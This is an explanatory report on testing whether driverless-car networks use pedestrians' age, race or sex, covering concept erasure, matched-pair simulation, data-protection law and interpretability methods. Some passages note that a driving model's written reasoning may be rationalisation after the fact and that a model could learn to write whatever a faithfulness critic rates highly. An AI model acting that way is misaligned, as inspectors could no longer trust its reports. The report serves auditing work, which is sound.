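Some of the most thorough evidence on blinding comes from medicine. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from diagnoses gave at most 0.61.

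The researchers then tried to remove the information about race from the images. The networks still predicted race from blurred images with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72, and a ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole. They also did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers concluded that making such models "colorblind" could be impossible, and recommended auditing results by race instead.

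Some kinds of image reveal less than others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. Race was harder to predict, and the networks seemed to rely on other differences between the patient groups. This finding helps little with cars, because age and sex are much easier to see in a street photograph than in an ultrasound.

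Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can detect race, but not that diagnostic networks use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided more direct evidence in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 diagnostic models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. In uncorrected models, the rate of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. When models predicted whether a patient was healthy, the correlation between how strongly they encoded age and the size of the gap between age groups was 0.82.

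Methods that discourage demographic shortcuts closed much of the gap on patients from the same hospital, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Similarly, if a manufacturer removes a bias using data from Munich, the car may still show that bias in Madrid.

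Yang and colleagues also found evidence in favour of removal, as adversarially trained models had the smallest average gaps across 42 tests on outside data. But fairer models were often less evenly calibrated across groups. That would be a serious drawback in a planner, which has to multiply probabilities.

Later studies give less reason to assume that a model uses a characteristic it encodes. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could read patients' sex from the models' representations with an AUC of 0.94, but removing its linear trace lowered diagnostic performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered performance by 0.018. A strongly encoded characteristic may therefore play almost no part in a decision. They also confirmed that linear removal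 is incomplete, since a small neural network could still read sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied LEACE to X-ray representations. In one model, a neural network's AUC for predicting age from the representations fell from 0.85 to 0.69, but the AUC for sex stayed at 0.99. Diagnostic performance dropped by only 0.01 to 0.02. Another model had wrongly called sick patients under 40 healthy at a rate 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group. Even partial removal reduced that difference to 5.4 points. But for patients over 80, the gap changed from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them.

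Some gaps arise instead from using one decision threshold for all groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces differences in false alarms to this cause. The racial difference was significant in 25 of 26 models whose training reports contained no demographic terms, and it was about as large in models built on an untrained, randomly initialised encoder. A manufacturer cannot expect to close such a gap by blinding the network. Pedestrian detectors also apply a single confidence threshold to everyone, so a manufacturer should check the threshold before concluding that the representation is at fault.

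None of these studies tested a car. They support removal as a way to reduce a bias, but not as proof that a network does not use age.

### Which methods still work in end-to-end cars

An end-to-end network has no injury model from which to exclude age, so engineers cannot use separate routes. They can apply erasure to the network's internal numbers, but may have to do so in many places. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a vision-language model writes the reasoning and a separate action module produces the path. At every layer, the action module has access to the vision-language model's stored values for the images, the car's recent movement and the text. If engineers erased age at one layer, the module could still get it from another. Belrose and colleagues have erased concepts at every layer of language models, but the guarantee at each layer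 covers only linear classifiers.

Engineers could instead alter the images before the network receives them, for example by replacing every pedestrian with a standard figure. The figure would have to keep the person's position, posture and movement so that the car could predict where the person was going, but posture and movement also carry information about age. Cruder methods, such as blurring, would make pedestrians harder to detect, and the X-ray experiments suggest that these methods would also leave traces of the forbidden characteristic.

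A restricted interface after the network looks more promising. The network would drive as usual, but whenever a choice between manoeuvres shifted risk from one person to another, a small hand-written planner would decide. The planner would receive only position, speed, a standard outline and road-user class. Many cars already have a separate layer that can veto the network's proposals, so manufacturers could extend that layer instead of starting again.

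The small planner must not depend on the network for its options. If the network proposed only paths that passed close to the old man, even a neutral planner would have to pick one of them. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues avoids this by using a fixed scheme to generate candidate paths from the car's current state. The drawback of using a small planner is that a simpler program takes over in some of the hardest situations, and it may predict less accurately what people are about to do. A manufacturer would have to show that making the car more neutral does not lead to more collisions.

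### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the action

Using a model's written explanation as evidence of what affected its decision assumes that the car's path depends on the text. We make this assumption if we infer that a child's age affected the decision because a model such as Alpamayo writes that it is slowing down for a child at the kerb, or that age had no effect because the explanation mentions only "a pedestrian".

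Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this assumption on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They left the camera images unchanged, edited each model's reasoning and let the model produce a new path. One type of edit replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. To separate meaning from wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Changing the meaning moved the path only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. One of the four models, Alpamayo-1.5, had been trained with reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA used in *Alpamayo-R1* to align reasoning with action.

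Two other studies support the same conclusion. Song and colleagues, in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning hardly changed the planning scores, whereas leaving out information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. Chembu, Rao and colleagues, in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car's behaviour and how that behaviour would change if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Models that gave better answers did not tend to plan more accurate paths.

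The architecture helps explain these results. Alpamayo's action module has access to the images as well as the text, so it can respond to a child the text never mentions. In some other designs, the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that their explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

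The word "child" in a written explanation therefore shows that the model recognised a child, which is useful when checking whether it can take extra care. Neither the presence nor the absence of the word shows whether age affected the path, so an inspector should not accept a log of explanations that contain no age words as proof of compliance with either rule.

Researchers are trying to tie a driving model's written reasoning more closely to its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards the model for an accurate path and for reasoning that a separate critic model rates as faithful. This may help, but a model could also learn to write whatever the critic rates highly.

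A manufacturer could make the path depend on the text by cutting the action module off from the images. The text would then be a restricted interface, and an inspector could search it for references to age. But words convey distances and speeds poorly to a car that has to react within a fraction of a second. The inspector would also have to look for more than the word "child", because "a small figure with a school bag" conveys the same information.

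## Testing whether behaviour changes with the pedestrian

A car's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted, but an inspector can change the pedestrian and see whether the car acts differently. This matched-pair test needs no access to the network, so it works equally well on a modular planner and an end-to-end system. It also directly tests the broad rule that a choice between people must not change with their age, sex, race or disability.

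### Running the same scene twice

The tester builds a simulation of the scene in which the lorry sheds its load, with the old man on the traffic island and the girl at the kerb. The tester fixes everyone's position, speed and path, and gives both pedestrians the same clothes. After the car has driven through the scene once, the tester changes one characteristic of one person, for instance by making the girl a 75-year-old woman, and runs the scene again from the same starting state.

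The tester compares which way the car went, when it began to brake and how much clearance it left each person. The car's direction matters most in an emergency, while the timing of braking and the clearance show small shifts in risk during ordinary driving. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference counts, because otherwise it is easy to explain away an awkward result.

The tester should swap the two people as well as changing one of them. In the earlier example with a 75-year-old on the left and a 25-year-old on the right, the planner that counted remaining years changed its choice only when the two people swapped places. The tester should also look for the car's tipping point by moving the person on the left a few centimetres at a time, which changes the probability of hitting them, until the car goes the other way.

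With a 0.12 probability of hitting the person on the right, the three planners from that example go left as long as the probability of hitting the person on the left is below these values:

| Planner | 75-year-old on the left | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Age-aware injury model, equal weights | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Pooled injury model, equal weights | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Age-aware injury model, weighted by remaining years | 0.22 | 0.07 |

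Only the planner that ignores age has the same tipping point before and after the swap. The tipping points of the other two shift in opposite directions, so the test also shows whom the car favours. Under the broad rule, either shift is a breach. Under the narrow rule, the tester would still have to calculate how large a shift the difference in injuries justifies.

Repeating a run in a simulator does not always give the same result. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that reconstructs real drives from camera and lidar recordings. When the researchers repeated runs without changing anything, the collision outcome changed in 5.1 per cent of cases for one driving model and 6.1 per cent for another. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs also varied in CARLA, a widely used open-source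 simulator, most of all after collisions and when the computer was under heavy load. A tester should therefore compare decisions made before any impact, and include control pairs in which the pedestrian stays the same. The tester can attribute a difference in behaviour to the pedestrian's age only if it is larger than the variation between the control runs.

### What to hold fixed when age changes the body

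Height, proportions and gait all change with age, so a tester has to choose which of them to change along with it.

| What the tester changes | What stays fixed | What a difference in behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| Face and hair | Body, gait, path and speed | The car responds to the face or hair |
| Face, hair, height and proportions | Path and speed | The car responds to how old someone looks |
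| All of these, plus gait and speed | Starting position and destination | The car responds to looks, movement or both |

The middle version best matches the broad rule, which covers the effects of age on appearance but lets the car respond to observed movements. Changing only the face and hair is a weak test because a face takes up few pixels at 30 metres, and an adult's body with a child's face resembles nobody in the training data. Changing everything shows how the car would treat a real child, but a difference in its behaviour might only mean that it responded lawfully to the child's movements.

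A tester can isolate height by comparing a twelve-year-old and an adult who are both 150 cm tall, then comparing that adult with one who is 180 cm tall. If the car treats the two shorter people alike but the taller adult differently, it is responding to height. This behaviour would satisfy a rule that permits proxies but could breach the broad rule.

Gait is harder to classify. A child takes more steps than an adult walking at the same speed, and the broad rule does not specify whether step rate counts as movement or appearance. A regulator would have to decide this before anyone could pass or fail a car on how it responds to gait.

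A parked van can hide a child but not an adult, so the tester should start with open views and record when the car detects each person. Otherwise, a difference in detection could be mistaken for a preference.

Some differences in behaviour are permitted. In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) built a system in CARLA that classifies pedestrians as children, adults or seniors and applies a different braking margin to each group. Compared with uniform braking, this reduced dangerous encounters by 60 per cent for children and 54.5 per cent for seniors. A matched-pair test would flag the system, but the broad rule permits extra caution if it does not materially endanger anyone else. To check whether the system meets that condition, the tester must include other road users in the scene, such as a cyclist alongside and a car behind, and measure the risk to them too.

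### How many runs the test needs

Suppose that, in forced choices, a car steers towards the person on the left 50 per cent of the time when that person is young and 52 per cent of the time when that person is old. If the tester uses separate random scenes for the two groups, the number of runs needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.52 and 0.50. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 9,800 runs per group, or 19,600 in total.

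The number is so high because scenes differ in many ways that have nothing to do with age, such as road width or the position of parked cars. Pairing removes this variation by comparing each scene with itself, so only pairs in which the decision changed count as evidence. If age changes the decision in 2 per cent of scenes, always to the older person's disadvantage, and the simulator adds no random variation, about 390 pairs are enough, and the tester would expect about eight changed decisions. Even six would be convincing if they all went the same way, because that would happen by chance only once in 32 times.

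Random variation reduces this advantage. If another 5 per cent of decisions flip by chance, the tester needs about 1,370 pairs, or 2,740 runs, which is about a seventh of the 19,600 needed with separate samples. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its CARLA driving scenarios took about 13 minutes each. At that speed, one computer would need 177 days for 19,600 runs and 25 days for 2,740. A forced choice takes only seconds, so a real test should be much faster.

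Pairing also reduces the number of passes needed to detect a difference in clearance. Suppose a tester wants to detect an average difference of 2 cm, and clearance has a standard deviation of 40 cm across scenes. With separate samples, the tester would need about 6,300 passes per group. If the difference within each pair has a standard deviation of 15 cm, about 440 pairs are enough.

A manufacturer will often want to show that age has no effect. Let q be the true share of scenes in which age changes the decision. The probability of finding no changed decision in 3,000 independent pairs is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.001. If the test finds none, the 95 per cent upper bound on q is therefore about 0.1 per cent.

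This calculation assumes a simulator that gives identical results every time. If the decision changes by chance in 5 per cent of pairs, 3,000 pairs will produce about 150 changed decisions even if the car ignores age. The tester can then only check whether the changes favour one age group overall, and can measure that net effect to within about 0.8 percentage points. A car that favoured the young in some scenes and the old in others could still pass. To detect this, the tester has to repeat both versions of each scene many times.

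The pairs must also be independent. A tester might create 3,000 pairs from 100 streets, with 30 small variations of each. If results from the same street have a correlation of 0.1, these pairs carry about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.4 per cent.

The 9,800 runs and the 0.1 per cent bound apply only to the conditions from which the scenes were sampled. The formulas assume that the tester draws scenes at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, so results from dry streets in daylight don't show how the car behaves in snow at night. Even a random sample of ordinary traffic would be nearly useless for testing emergencies, because if one scene in 10,000 forces a choice between people, 3,000 scenes will probably contain none. A tester needs a separate sample of forced choices, many of them close to the tipping point, and the bound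 then covers only the kinds of emergency in that sample.

### Experiments so far

Yoldas and colleagues tested language models on written street scenes that were identical except for how the pedestrian was described. They removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex, then added a characteristic such as disability, ethnicity or religion. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95 per cent of pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6 per cent of those with any other disability label. GPT-4o stopped less often for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs than for Jews, and the difference was tiny but statistically significant. A large enough sample will make even a trivial effect significant, so a regulator needs a threshold for how large an effect matters.

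Mentioning a characteristic in a text also draws attention to it. Qwen-3 stopped most often when the description omitted the pedestrian's sex, so the mention itself may account for part of the effect. Adding an irrelevant detail instead, such as jacket colour, would help show how much.

Yoldas and colleagues could not change only the pedestrian in a photograph, so they asked four vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, whether the car should stop. Separately, they asked the models about the pedestrian's apparent characteristics, such as gender and skin colour. They compared only scenes where the model had already judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35 per cent of the people it took to be women and 28 per cent of those it took to be men. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 per cent of the people it labelled "fair white"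 and none of those it labelled as having very dark skin.

These comparisons are weaker than matched pairs because the photographs also differ in street, lighting and distance. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the surroundings may have influenced the results. They had to leave out GPT-4o because it refused to guess people's characteristics. This refusal is a safeguard against profiling, but it also prevented them from testing the model for bias.

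In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased one object at a time from 210 street scenes and had an image generator fill the gap with plausible background. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They then measured how far each change moved the path predicted by Alpamayo 1, one of NVIDIA's driving models. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Erasing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, and erasing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres.

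The same technique could replace a pedestrian with an older or younger one, although Panda and colleagues did not try this. Their results also depended heavily on chance. When they repeated the test with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's chance choices), only about 40 per cent of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three. They also blanked out every camera except the front one and used a single still image, so the model may behave differently in normal use.

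*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* tested a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator, using figures in similar clothes. Sex and skin tone made little difference, but the detector was consistently worse at detecting children, whose bodies are smaller. CARLA's figures show little skin apart from their faces and hands, so this was not a demanding test of skin tone.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 written crash dilemmas using the nine factors of the Moral Machine experiment and estimated how much each factor changed a language model's choices. It also scored each model by how far its preferences were from those of the human respondents. This score is unsuitable for enforcing a ban on using age, because the respondents strongly favoured the young. A model that ignored age would, other things being equal, score worse than one that shared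 their preference. The separate estimate for age would be more useful to a regulator, but a model's answer to a written dilemma does not show how a car would steer.

These experiments show that the method is practical and that some general-purpose models react to personal characteristics. None of them used matched pairs to test a complete driving system like those now in commercial use, so they do not show whether any robotaxi reacts to those characteristics.

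### Whether the simulator is credible enough

For EU approval, the authority accepts evidence from simulation if it finds the simulator credible. The assessment in Annex III of the EU regulation covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits its purpose. Ciuffo and colleagues devote an appendix of their voluntary guidance to this assessment, covering how the manufacturer manages and describes the simulator, followed by verification and validation. Verification checks that the software computes its model correctly, while validation checks that the model matches reality, for example by comparing simulated braking with braking on a test track.

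Annex III does not require a demographic test. The European Commission's example scenarios classify pedestrians by whether they are crossing on a crosswalk, crossing elsewhere or walking along the pavement. But the manufacturer has to justify the assumptions behind its scenarios, and critical scenarios should include foreseeable values that no database yet contains. An authority could therefore reasonably ask for scenarios with pedestrians of different ages and heights.

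The manufacturer also has to list every input and describe how each one affects the car's behaviour. In an end-to-end system, an input may be a whole camera image, and listing it does not show how the image of a pedestrian affects the car. Matched pairs would help to show this.

A simulator may be credible for testing general safety but unsuitable for comparing how a car treats different groups of pedestrians. One of the driving models that Li and colleagues tested in AETHER detected only 69 per cent of the pedestrians they had inserted. If a car fails to detect a person in both versions of a scene, changing that person's age cannot affect its decision, so missed pedestrians can make a biased car look neutral. Conversely, if the simulator draws children less realistically than adults, the car may appear to respond to age when it is responding to the flaw in the image.

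Emergency manoeuvres make this worse, because simulators built from recorded drives become less accurate as the car leaves the recorded path. Li and colleagues found that one model's detection stayed reliable up to 3 metres to the side of that path, and another's up to 2 metres. They mark each moment of a simulation as trustworthy or not, based on the car's direction and its distance from the recorded path. A tester could exclude pairs in which the car made its choice at a moment marked untrustworthy.

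Test results also depend on how simulated pedestrians move. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), CARLA's standard pedestrians were in a collision in 23.3 per cent of runs. A more realistic model reduced this to 7.5 per cent, which is still higher than in real traffic. If simulated children and adults follow the same unrealistic walking program, a test meant to vary movement with age will not show how the car treats real children.

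A demographic test would therefore require validating the simulator separately for each group. The manufacturer could film adults, children and wheelchair users on a closed track, reproduce the same scenes in the simulator, and check that the car detects each group as well in the simulator as on the track. It could also put adult and child dummies in identical positions on the track, drive the car at low speed, and compare its real braking with the simulation.

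The tester should also run the test on a car with a known bias. For example, an engineer could add a small program that shifts the car's path 10 cm towards older people. If the test doesn't detect the shift, finding no bias in the unmodified car is very little evidence that it has none.

### Labelled people and data protection law

Testing whether a system uses race or disability requires data that records those characteristics. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin and health data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Information about a disability usually counts as health data. Age and sex are not special categories, so a company can label them under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which still require a legal basis and limit the data to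 what is necessary.

One exception is explicit consent. That works for volunteers on a test track but not for thousands of passers-by in street recordings.

The AI Act separately lets organisations process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier version of this allowance covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened it by adding Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. Article 4a has been in force since 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

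To meet the conditions, a company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must restrict and document access to the data, not pass them to anyone else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity.

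Manufacturers of driverless cars, however, probably cannot use this allowance. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only a few listed articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B of Annex I, which includes vehicle approval law, and Article 4a is not one of them. A carmaker therefore apparently can't use Article 4a to test a driving system for racial bias, although a bank can use it to test a lending model. A supplier might argue that a pedestrian detector not yet built into a car is one of the "other AI systems" that the article covers, but this is uncertain. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding Article 4a to the list in Article 2(2).

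A separate reform of the GDPR is still under negotiation. EU member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org. Until that reform or another change gives carmakers a clear legal basis, they will mostly have to rely on consent and synthetic people.

Synthetic pedestrians are better for matched pairs because a tester can change a simulated person's skin tone and leave everything else the same. In *RESFL* (2025), researchers matched each of CARLA's pedestrian figures by eye to a shade on the ten-point Monk Skin Tone scale, so they did not have to label any real person in the simulated scenes. But skin tone is only one visible sign of race, so a car that ignores it might still respond to hair, facial features or clothing. Testing for disability takes more work because the tester needs to simulate wheelchairs,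 white canes and unusual gaits realistically.

Manufacturers still need real people to check that the synthetic ones are realistic. A manufacturer could recruit paid volunteers from each group, obtain their explicit consent, and record them walking or wheeling the same routes on a closed track. Under the GDPR, volunteers may withdraw their consent at any time, so the manufacturer should recruit enough people in each group that it can still make the comparison after deleting one person's recordings.

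## Testing whether the characteristic is used inside the model

Matched pairs show whether a car treats older and younger pedestrians differently, but only in the kinds of scene the tester has run, and they do not show why. The reason matters under the narrow rule, which lets a car use age to predict movement but not to decide how much an injury counts. An inspector with access to the network can look for the reason in its internal numbers.

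A network encodes age if somebody could work out a pedestrian's age from its representation of them, and it uses age if changing that information would change its decision. A network can encode age without using it. Similarly, a digital photograph's file usually contains the time of the shot, but that time doesn't affect the printed picture. A car's network will almost certainly encode age, and neither the narrow rule nor the broad one forbids this.

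### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that an inspector trains to read a characteristic from a network's representation. To build one for age, the inspector runs the network on several thousand scenes, each with one child or one adult, and records the activations, the numbers that the network computes at a given layer. The inspector trains the probe on most of these records and tests it on the rest. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

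score = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ + b

Here r₁ to rₙ are the activations. Training sets the coefficients c and the constant b so that the score tends to be positive for children and negative for adults. If half the pedestrians in the test scenes are children, a probe that has learned nothing will be right about 50 per cent of the time.

If most of the children in the scenes are near schools, the probe may score highly by detecting schools. Matched pairs prevent this, because the child and the adult appear in the same streets. The probe may also have memorised the simulated figures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying how networks work internally, describes training the same probe on random labels as a control for this. In a simulator, the inspector could toss a coin to label each figure "child" or "adult" and keep that label in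 every scene. A probe that scores 92 per cent on real ages and 88 per cent on the random labels has mostly learned to recognise individual figures. If it scores only 55 per cent on the random labels, the representation contains information about age.

Even then, the probe shows only that the layer contains information about age, which later layers may ignore. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe misses nonlinear patterns like the one in the earlier example with four pedestrians. A more powerful probe might find such a pattern, but a very powerful one can also find patterns in noise, especially with few test scenes. The inspector may also have probed the wrong layer. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against inferring use from a high score or absence from a low one.

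### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses the properties it encodes. Other researchers had already shown that networks encode properties they do not need. Elazar and colleagues reasoned that if a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. They tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words, by removing grammatical properties such as whether a word is a noun.

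Their method trains a linear probe and then subtracts the part of the representation that the probe relies on:

r′ = r − [(r · c) / (c · c)] c

If r is (5, 2) and the probe uses only the first number, so c is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

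Before any property was removed, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The table gives percentages for four of the six properties tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | Words predicted after removing the property | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
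| Part of speech, in 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, yet removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a great deal of harm, far more than random removal. The last row shows the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret, because removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much harm. Across all six properties, how well a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much its removal mattered, though six is a small number for a correlation.

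The results also depended on whether the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training. When they did, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than removing random information did. Similarly, a car's network might use age at night, when other information about a pedestrian is scarcer, but not in daylight.

A model may still use information that a probe can't detect. The later layers of a driving network are much more complex than a linear probe, so they could use information that the probe misses. Elazar and colleagues also wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information, but that follows only if the rest of the network is as simple as the probe.

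For a car in a forced choice, an inspector can express the result of this kind of removal, known as ablation, as a change in probability:

effect = P(left | r) − P(left | r′)

Suppose the car goes left with probability 0.70 before the inspector removes age from the representation and 0.52 afterwards, a change of 0.18. If removing random directions changes the probability by 0.02, the network was probably using age or something closely tied to it. If removing random directions changes it by 0.17, the experiment has shown little except that the network is easy to damage. If the car always makes the same choice in the same scene, the inspector can count the scenes in which the removal changes that choice.

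### Swapping activations between two runs

Ablation can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal driving. Activation patching reduces this risk by using values from a real run. The inspector runs the network on both versions of a matched pair, then reruns it on one version, replacing one component's activations with those it had on the other version.

Suppose the car goes left, towards a pedestrian, with probability 0.70 when that pedestrian is 75 and 0.30 when the pedestrian is 25. The inspector repeats the scene with the 75-year-old but inserts one component's activations from the scene with the 25-year-old, and the probability falls to 0.40. The component's share of the total effect of age is

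(0.40 − 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.70) = 0.75

Three quarters of the difference in treatment can therefore pass through this component.

Path patching, a finer version, changes only the values that one component sends to another. It could help an inspector enforce the narrow rule by sending the 25-year-old's values only to the part of the network that forecasts movement. If that removed nearly all of the difference in treatment, the car would be using age mainly for forecasting, which the narrow rule allows. But an end-to-end network may not have a separate part that forecasts movement, and if it does, the inspector would first have to find it.

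The inspector's choices can affect the result. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of replacement input can change the outcome of patching, and that switching from probabilities to another measure can change which components appear most important. An inspector should therefore fix these choices in advance and repeat the test with several pairs of inputs.

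### When two components carry the same information

Networks often carry the same information in more than one place. Suppose components A and B both register whether the person on the left is old. The car goes left with probability 0.9 if at least one of them registers "old", and with probability 0.5 if neither does. With a 75-year-old on the left, ablation gives these results:

| Age removed from | Probability of going left | Effect |
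|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.9 | – |
| A only | 0.9 | 0 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Age raises the probability that the car endangers this person from 0.5 to 0.9, but an inspector who tested one component at a time would find no effect for either A or B, and might report that the car does not use age.

Patching in the opposite direction would expose the problem here. With a 25-year-old on the left, neither component registers "old" and the probability is 0.5. Inserting either A's or B's value alone from the scene with the 75-year-old raises the probability to 0.9. But this test fails if the car's choice changes only when both components register "old", because inserting one value then has no effect, although removing one does. An inspector therefore has to patch in both directions, and could still miss more complicated arrangements.

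Testing combinations of components quickly becomes impractical. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the inspector would have to test each combination in many scenes.

Redundancy of this kind is common in real networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study of language models published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers identify as producing a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. Age could therefore influence a car's choices through components outside the identified circuit.

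A manufacturer's claim to have removed age from its model needs the same caution. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Redundancy does not weaken a matched-pair test in the same way, because replacing the old man with a young one in the image affects the input to every component, including any backups. The test therefore measures the total effect of age in the scenes tested, while patching helps to explain how that effect arises. If the two disagree about the same scenes, the inspector should trust the matched pairs.

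### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

To use ablation or patching, an inspector has to decide what to alter. A layer may contain thousands of numbers, and researchers have often found that a single one responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

r = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

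Each v is a fixed direction in the representation, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current scene. Training favours accurate reconstruction but penalises active features, so most strengths are zero at any moment. For the girl at the kerb, the active features might correspond to "person", "close to the road" and "small body". The autoencoder does not name the features, so somebody has to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and work out what they have in common.

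Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined such features with a fast approximation of patching. Patching each feature separately would take at least one run per feature. They instead used the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, to estimate the effects of many features together:

effect ≈ gradient × change in the feature

The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, make up the circuit. In tests of whether a small language model matched verbs to their subjects, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance. It took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half of the performance.

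They then used a circuit to remove gender from an occupation classifier. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses based on short biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers inspected each of the circuit's 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant to occupation, such as those that promote words associated with women. They switched those 55 features off.

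They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on gender here is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 per cent means the answer is unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on occupation | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
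| With 55 features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers did not need balanced training data, and the method can be used without knowing in advance which irrelevant signal the classifier has learned. This helps inspectors, because a car may rely on a proxy that nobody thought to test.

However, the experiment was much easier than inspecting a car would be. The underlying model had 70 million parameters, the classifier chose between two occupations, and the researchers could read all 67 features themselves. Their autoencoders also left 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts. These captured relevant features that a general autoencoder had missed, and accuracy on occupation rose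 by a further 1.7 per cent.

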